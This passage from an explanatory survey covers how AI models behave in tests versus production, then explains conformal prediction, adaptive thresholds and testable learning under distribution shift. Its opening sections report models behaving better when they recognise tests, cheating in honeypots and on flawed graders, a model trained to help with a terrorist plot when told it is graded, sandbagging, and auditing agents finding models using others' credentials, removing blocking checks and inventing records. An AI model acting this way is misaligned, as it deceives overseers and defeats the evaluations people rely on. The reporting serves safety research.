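These percentages alone do not prove that the guess caused the behaviour, because some warnings may have looked suspicious and also been easy to misjudge for other reasons. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

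In the formula for the gap, a is therefore an average over different beliefs about the test. A model that believes it is being tested for caution may behave better than usual, and one that believes it is being tested for something else may behave worse. So a developer who knows only how often a model recognises tests can't predict even the direction of the gap.

The size of the gap is less certain than the effect of the stated objective, because the test and production cases matched only approximately. If the production warnings were clearer or easier to obey, the models would have done better there even if they had never recognised a test. Six models are also too few to establish a general pattern. Still, OpenAI reports that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for comparing models.

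### Evidence that tests can flatter a model

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment from November 2026 in which a model cheated less when told it was being tested, as developers fear. The experiment placed Anthropic's models in a honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into cheating. When the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The write-up describes the results as very tentative, and they come from a couple of days' work and one environment.

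The added line announces a test and describes it as a measure of behaviour, so it is closer to Hsu and Arnesen's stated objective than to their bare announcement. The two experiments may therefore be consistent. They also used different models and tasks.

Fable 5.2 cheated very little in most of the honeypots in a larger collection, averaging about 10%. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grading had exploitable flaws. As far as peralice could tell, it lied and exploited weak grading about as much as Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated about three times as often in the honeypots. A low cheating rate in environments that look like traps may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in other environments.

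Training can also produce the opposite pattern, a model that behaves worse when it expects to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues, published in August 2026, in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot, but it could be induced to help if the prompt said it would be graded and the environment contained a visible grader. Nobody would release such a model, but the experiment shows that behavior in tests and in production can differ greatly in either direction.

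### The developers' own conclusions

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that behaviour in tests is incomplete evidence about behaviour in production. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, which says the company's models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The Risk Report also raises the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment. Anthropic is working on more realistic tests but acknowledges that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect.

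OpenAI relies on three kinds of evidence and describes the weaknesses of each:

- Fixed tests can compare models and detect the return of a known fault. An environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers have to keep improving the tests and checking them against production.
- Observation during training and real use covers a wider range of tasks. Monitors can miss misbehaviour, though, and safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done next. Simulated deployment makes models easier to compare, but inconsistent results from a simulated tool can still give the simulation away.
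- Auditing agents, which are models with a large computing budget, change the task repeatedly in search of a failure. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones.

An audit can show that a failure is possible, but it does not estimate how often it happens in production, because the auditor chooses the situations most likely to cause it. OpenAI expects to combine all three kinds of evidence and warns that what was enough for confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

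The companies also choose which of their own tests to run and which results to publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from 13 November 2026, describes an outside check. Staff from Transluce, an AI research organisation, will spend six weeks at OpenAI studying how well its internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and will report their findings to the company and the public.

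## Guarantees that are checked or updated during use

A developer can't test a model in advance on inputs that nobody has anticipated, but the deployed system can check each input as it arrives. Suppose a tumour detector runs twice on every tissue image, once on the image x and once on Rx, a copy rotated by a quarter turn. Let f(x) be the probability of a tumour that it returns. If the disagreement

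s(x) = |f(x) − f(Rx)|

exceeds a threshold q, the system declines to answer and passes the image to a pathologist.

### What the check guarantees by itself

Whenever the system answers, the two outputs differ by at most q. This guarantee holds for any input from any hospital, but it covers only one rotation of one image, so the system as a whole is not invariant. Suppose f returns 0.60 for an image, 0.68 after one quarter turn and 0.80 after two. With q = 0.1, the system answers when given the original image but declines when given the copy rotated by one quarter turn. Comparing all four orientations would remove this inconsistency, but the developer could also average the outputs of the same four runs, which would make the detector exactly invariant.

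As with any invariance test, agreement between the outputs doesn't show that the answer is right. It therefore matters both how often the system declines to answer and how often its answers are wrong. Bounding either rate requires an assumption about the inputs.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, sets the threshold q from data. The developer computes s(x) for a calibration set of 999 held-out images and sorts the scores. To decline at most 10% of new images, the developer sets q to the 900th smallest score, because 0.9 × (999 + 1) = 900.

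The next image adds a 1,000th score. If nothing distinguishes the new image from the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The new score is at or below q exactly when it is among the 900 smallest, which has a probability of 90% if there are no ties. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) prove more generally that, for n calibration scores and a target error of α, the probability is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

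So far, this limits only how often the system declines. To limit errors, the score has to involve the correct label, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that the argument works for any score function. One possible choice is

s(x, y) = 1 − min(p_y(x), p_y(Rx)),

where p_y is the probability that the detector gives to label y. The developer computes this score for 999 images with known labels and again takes the 900th smallest as q. For a new image, the system lists every label whose score is at most q. It answers if the list has exactly one label and declines otherwise.

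Suppose q = 0.7. If the detector assigns "tumour" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.75 in the two orientations, only "tumour" is on the list, and the system answers. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, both labels score 0.9, which is above q, so the list is empty and the system declines to answer.

The list contains the correct label with probability at least 90%, no matter how poor the detector is. This guarantee applies to all images taken together, so the error rate can be higher among the images the system answers. For example, if 10% of the lists are wrong and the system answers only half of the images, including all those with wrong lists, then 20% of its answers are wrong.

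#### Exchangeability

The ranking argument requires the calibration and deployment data to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Images from the training set are usually not exchangeable with new ones, because the detector has adapted to them and their scores tend to be too low. Images from three familiar hospitals are also not exchangeable with those from a fourth that uses a different stain.

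Tibshirani and colleagues measured what happens when exchangeability fails. They built prediction intervals meant to contain the true sound level 90% of the time, using 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Across 5,000 random splits of the data, the intervals contained the true level 90.2% of the time on average. The average fell to 82.2% when they resampled the test data to favour certain values of two input variables.

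#### An average over inputs

Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all images. If one scanner produces a tenth of them, the 90% could still hold with the list wrong for every image from that scanner, as long as it was right for the rest. The developer can calibrate each scanner separately, given enough labelled images from each, but cannot extend the guarantee to every individual input. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs from 2012 and 2014 that any method with 90% coverage at almost every input, for every distribution, must produce intervals of infinite expected length wherever inputs vary continuously.

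The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 independent scores and no ties, the true coverage for a particular set has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so it is usually between 88% and 92%.

### Weighting for a known shift

If the developer knows how the inputs have shifted, weighting the calibration scores can restore the guarantee. The weight w(x) is the likelihood ratio, or how common an input is in deployment divided by how common it was in calibration. Suppose 10% of the calibration images are dark, but 50% of the deployment images are. Each dark image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The threshold is now the score at which the running total of the weights reaches 90% of their sum.

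The total includes the new image's own weight, with its score treated as infinite. If this weight exceeds 10% of the total, the threshold is also infinite, so every label is on the list and the system declines. Declining is sensible for an image that is common in deployment but rare in the calibration data.

In the wing experiment, weighting raised the average coverage from 82.2% to 90.8%. The researchers had created the shift, so they knew the exact weights. They then estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell unlabelled deployment inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from deployment, the weight is p/(1 − p). Coverage with the estimated weights was 91.0%. One kind of classifier sometimes returned p = 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 0.99.

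Weighting reduces the effective sample size, which is commonly estimated as (Σw)²/Σw² and is about 360 for the 999 tissue images. According to *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), developers must also aim for a stricter target if they want the guarantee to hold with high probability for their own calibration set, not just on average. In the paper's example, a small group of inputs is about 21 times as common in deployment as in training. Under bounds that scale with the largest weight, the calibration set is then effectively 21 times smaller, so 999 scores would count as about 48.

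The method assumes that the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. It also does not work for kinds of input absent from the calibration data, such as images with an entirely new stain.

### A threshold that adapts

Often nobody knows the shift in advance, and it may continue to change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, therefore adjust the error level after every prediction. At step t, the system builds its list with a working error level α(t). Let err be 1 if the list missed the correct label and 0 if it did not. The next level is

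α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err),

where α is the long-run target and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes later lists longer. A correct list raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore balances nine correct lists.

For any sequence of inputs, even one that an adversary chooses, the average error over T steps satisfies

|average of err − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ)/(Tγ).

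The proof relies on the working level staying between −γ and 1 + γ. If the level falls below zero, the list contains every label and cannot miss the correct one, so the level rises again. If it goes above one, the list is empty and must miss, which lowers the level. This keeps the number of misses close to its target. For a starting level of 0.1, the error rate after T images is within 181/T of the target. After 1,000 images, this shows only that the error rate is at most 28.1%, but after 10,000 it must be between 8.2% and 11.8%.

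#### Bad periods within a good average

The system can do badly for a while and still meet this bound. Over 800 images without a miss, the working level would rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the lists would become shorter. If a new scanner then arrived, up to 112 lists in a row could be wrong before the level fell below zero and the system declined everything. In that case, the error rate over all 912 images would be about 12%.

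The errors can also fall on one group indefinitely, as in the scanner example, because the rule makes no lasting correction while the overall error rate stays at 10%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues study a closely related rule that moves the threshold directly. They report that with a constant step size, coverage swings endlessly between almost none and almost complete, even when the data are independent and come from a single distribution. Shrinking the steps at a suitable rate removes the swings if the scores stabilize, but smaller steps make the rule slower to react to a later shift.

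#### Labels that arrive late or never

The rule needs the correct label to compute err. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock prices, where the correct answer is available the next day. For 12 stocks, they predicted intervals for volatility (the square of the daily return) with a target coverage of 90%, using a standard model refitted on the previous 1,250 trading days. They highlight four stocks for which a fixed error level clearly failed. The fixed-level intervals often missed Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis, for example. With the adaptive rule, coverage over 500-day windows stayed within the range expected from chance, and the rule also did well on the other eight stocks. This is good evidence that the rule can handle a natural shift, though an average over 500 days could hide two weeks of poor coverage.

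A tumour detector gets feedback more slowly. A pathologist may take days to confirm a diagnosis, and may never review the images that the system handles by itself. The system would then lack labels for the cases where its mistakes matter most.

The original score, |f(x) − f(Rx)|, needs no labels. The developer could apply the same rule with err = 1 whenever the system declines. This would keep the rate of declining near 10% for any sequence of images. But if a new scanner doubled every disagreement, the rule would raise the threshold until the system again declined only 10% of images. The developer would meet the target by answering images that the old threshold would have sent to a pathologist.

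### Accepting or rejecting a new source of data

A hospital that wants to use the detector can usually supply images long before it can supply labels. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, ask what a learning algorithm can guarantee from labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data. The algorithm either rejects the deployment data as a whole or accepts them and returns a classifier. In the simplest setting, one unknown function from a known class gives the correct labels in both places, and the algorithm must meet two conditions:

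- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm accepts, the classifier's error on the deployment distribution is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the deployment and training distributions are the same, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Soundness requires no assumption about the deployment inputs. Without completeness, an algorithm could satisfy the definition by always rejecting. Even with completeness, an algorithm may reject a benign shift. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024) calls it an important goal to find algorithms that accept whenever the shift is benign.

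#### Matching moments

The main method compares moments, which are the averages of the input variables and of their products, such as x₁, x₁² and x₁x₂. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the moments of the deployment inputs up to a chosen degree.
2. Reject if any of them differs too much from the corresponding training moment.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial to the labelled training data and use its sign as the classifier.

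To see why moments are enough, take two polynomials in one variable, a + bx and c + dx. Their squared difference is

(a − c)² + 2(a − c)(b − d)x + (b − d)²x².

The average squared difference between two linear polynomials in x depends only on the averages of x and x². If those averages are the same for the training and deployment inputs, two such polynomials that are close on the training inputs are also close on the deployment inputs. The proof assumes that the true classifier lies between two polynomials that are close on the training distribution. Matching moments keep these two close in deployment, so the fitted polynomial's error there is similar to its training error.

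The number of moments grows quickly, reaching about 4.6 million for products of up to four of 100 input variables. The 2023 results cover halfspaces (classifiers that compare a weighted sum with a threshold), intersections of halfspaces, decision trees and small logical formulas. The training inputs must follow particular distributions, mostly a standard Gaussian or random strings of +1 and −1.

#### Neural networks

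Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend the approach to networks that return a number. The activation functions (such as ReLU) must be Lipschitz, meaning their slope is limited. The training inputs may follow any distribution whose tails shrink faster than exponentially. For faster algorithms, the inputs must lie within a fixed distance of zero and satisfy hypercontractivity, a condition that ensures the tests pass when there is no shift.

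The table gives the running times for these bounded inputs. Here d is the number of inputs, M is a limit on the size of the labels, t is the number of layers of weights, and k is the number of units in the first hidden layer.

| Network | Running time |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer of sigmoid units | Polynomial in d, M and 1/ε |
| A single ReLU | Polynomial in d and M, exponential in 1/ε |
| Deeper sigmoid networks | Polynomial in d and M, exponential in (log 1/ε)^(t−1) |
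| Other Lipschitz networks | Polynomial in d and M, exponential in about k^1.5 · 2^(t−1)/ε |

For a network in the last row with k = 10, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is above 1,200 even before constants, so the general result is far from practical. The algorithm trains its own predictor by fitting polynomials, and guarantees that this predictor does nearly as well as a benchmark based on the best networks in the class. It cannot certify an existing model, such as a tumour detector that a hospital has already bought.

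The benchmark is the lowest training error that any network in the class achieves, plus λ, the lowest combined error of any single network on the training and deployment data. If images that look the same are labelled "tumour" in one hospital and "healthy" in another, λ is large and the bound is nearly useless. The algorithm cannot detect this from unlabelled images, so it may still accept. The 2023 paper proves for classification that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. The 2025 results also require a limit on the average size of the deployment labels, and some such limit is provably necessary.

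#### Declining single inputs

The detector in the running example declines individual images, whereas these algorithms reject the whole hospital. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) connects the two approaches. In the individual version, called PQ learning, the algorithm returns a classifier and a rule for when to decline. The rule may decline at most a share ε of inputs from the training distribution, but any number from the deployment distribution. The probability that the system answers a deployment input and is wrong must also be at most ε.

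The team proves that, if the training distribution can be anything, an efficient algorithm for either problem gives an efficient algorithm for the other. The harder direction starts from an algorithm that rejects whole data sets. A rejection shows that the algorithm can tell the two sources apart, at least slightly. By repeating this on smaller and smaller parts of the input space, the new algorithm separates the inputs into regions:

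- In some regions, the original algorithm accepts, and the new one uses the classifier it returns.
- Other regions contain almost only deployment inputs, and the new algorithm declines them.
- The remaining regions contain almost only training inputs, so errors there hardly matter in deployment.

The equivalence also shows that efficient algorithms are unlikely without assumptions about the training inputs, because such an algorithm, even for halfspaces, would solve a learning theory problem that has been open for decades. The paper avoids this obstacle by letting the algorithm request labels for training inputs of its choice before it receives the deployment data.

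### Learning for a stated class of transformations

Sometimes the developer can list the likely changes in advance, such as rotations or a range of stain colours. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, study learning from one training distribution D and a known set 𝒯 of transformations that preserve the correct label. Unlike Invariant Risk Minimization, this approach needs no data from several environments. The aim is to find the classifier h with the smallest worst-case error,

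max over T in 𝒯 of P[h(T(x)) ≠ y],

where (x, y) is a random labelled example from D.

The worst-case error is the maximum over transformations that are each applied to the whole distribution. Suppose half the images are misclassified only after a left turn and the other half only after a right turn. Each turn gives an error rate of 50%, so the worst-case error is 50%. But an attacker who could choose the turn for each image would succeed every time. The guarantee is therefore better suited to a hospital scanner that changes all images in the same way than to attacks that are adapted to each image.

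The natural learning rule picks the classifier with the smallest worst-case error on the training sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true worst-case error is within ε of the best possible in its class if the number of training examples is of the order of

(V + log(1/δ))/ε².

V, the VC dimension of the classifiers combined with the transformations, measures their flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that the combinations h(T(x)) can label in every possible way. Halving ε requires about four times as many examples.

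Adding transformations does not always increase V. If every transformation T is linear and the classifier starts with an unrestricted linear layer W, then W(Tx) = (WT)x, so the combination is another classifier of the same kind and V is no larger than for the classifiers alone. For k arbitrary transformations, V grows by at most about log k. For some infinite collections of transformations, V can be arbitrarily large even when the classifiers alone have a VC dimension of 1.

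Ordinary augmentation is enough if some classifier in the class makes no errors under any transformation. Otherwise, augmentation minimises the average error over the transformations and may leave a high error on one of them. Montasser and colleagues instead train repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the transformations with the most errors. For four quarter turns and ε = 0.1, their formula gives about 1,100 rounds of training.

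#### An unknown class

A developer who doesn't know which transformations matter can start with a large collection, but the worst-case objective may then be unhelpful. Suppose one classifier has errors of 1%, 1% and 49% under three transformations, and another has 49% under all three. Their worst-case errors are equal, so a developer using this objective may end up with either.

Montasser and colleagues therefore choose the classifier that has a training error of at most ε on the most transformations. With enough data, this classifier has a true error of at most 3ε on at least as many transformations as any classifier in the class can handle with an error of at most ε/3. The guarantee no longer covers every transformation, and the developer learns only after training which ones the classifier handles. The theorem also bounds the error for each transformation from its training error, so the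 developer can list the ones to rely on. Changes outside the collection are still not covered. The researchers tested their approach to known transformations only on synthetic bit strings, so its performance on natural shifts is still unknown.

### Failures found after the fact

Monitoring can reveal some failures only after they have happened. The adaptive rule reacts to a miss once the label arrives, and by then a doctor may have acted on the wrong answer. Testable learning needs a batch of deployment inputs, which a hospital can collect before it switches the classifier on. If the images change later, the hospital needs a new batch, and patients may receive wrong answers while it collects one. The invariance check runs before each answer, but it misses any failure that leaves the two outputs close together.

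Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an alarm that tests continuously whether the data are still exchangeable. In the tumour example, it could work on the disagreements alone:

1. For each new image, compute the share p of all disagreements so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one.
2. Start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 1.5 if p is at most 0.5, and by 0.5 if it is not.
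3. Raise the alarm if the stake reaches 20.

If the images remain exchangeable, the probability of ever raising the alarm is at most 1/20, however long the system runs. The alarm needs no labels, and its false-alarm limit does not depend on the threshold for declining. But even if every new disagreement is unusually large, the stake takes eight images to grow from 1 to 20. After a long quiet period, the stake will probably be far below 1, so the delay will be longer. More efficient betting rules shorten the delay but cannot remove it.

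An alarm also doesn't measure how much accuracy has fallen. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimates the drop from older labelled data by separating changes in the population from changes in how the model's input features are produced. For example, a hospital might treat more elderly patients and start recording a blood test in different units. In controlled settings, modelling both kinds of change generally improved estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help. These estimates depend on correctly identifying what has changed.

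Declining to answer is useful only if something safe can happen next. If a model declines to answer about a tissue image, a pathologist can examine it instead. Randomized smoothing can similarly abstain when its vote is too close. An aircraft controller must steer at every moment, so it needs a backup that is safe from any state in which the main controller might decline.
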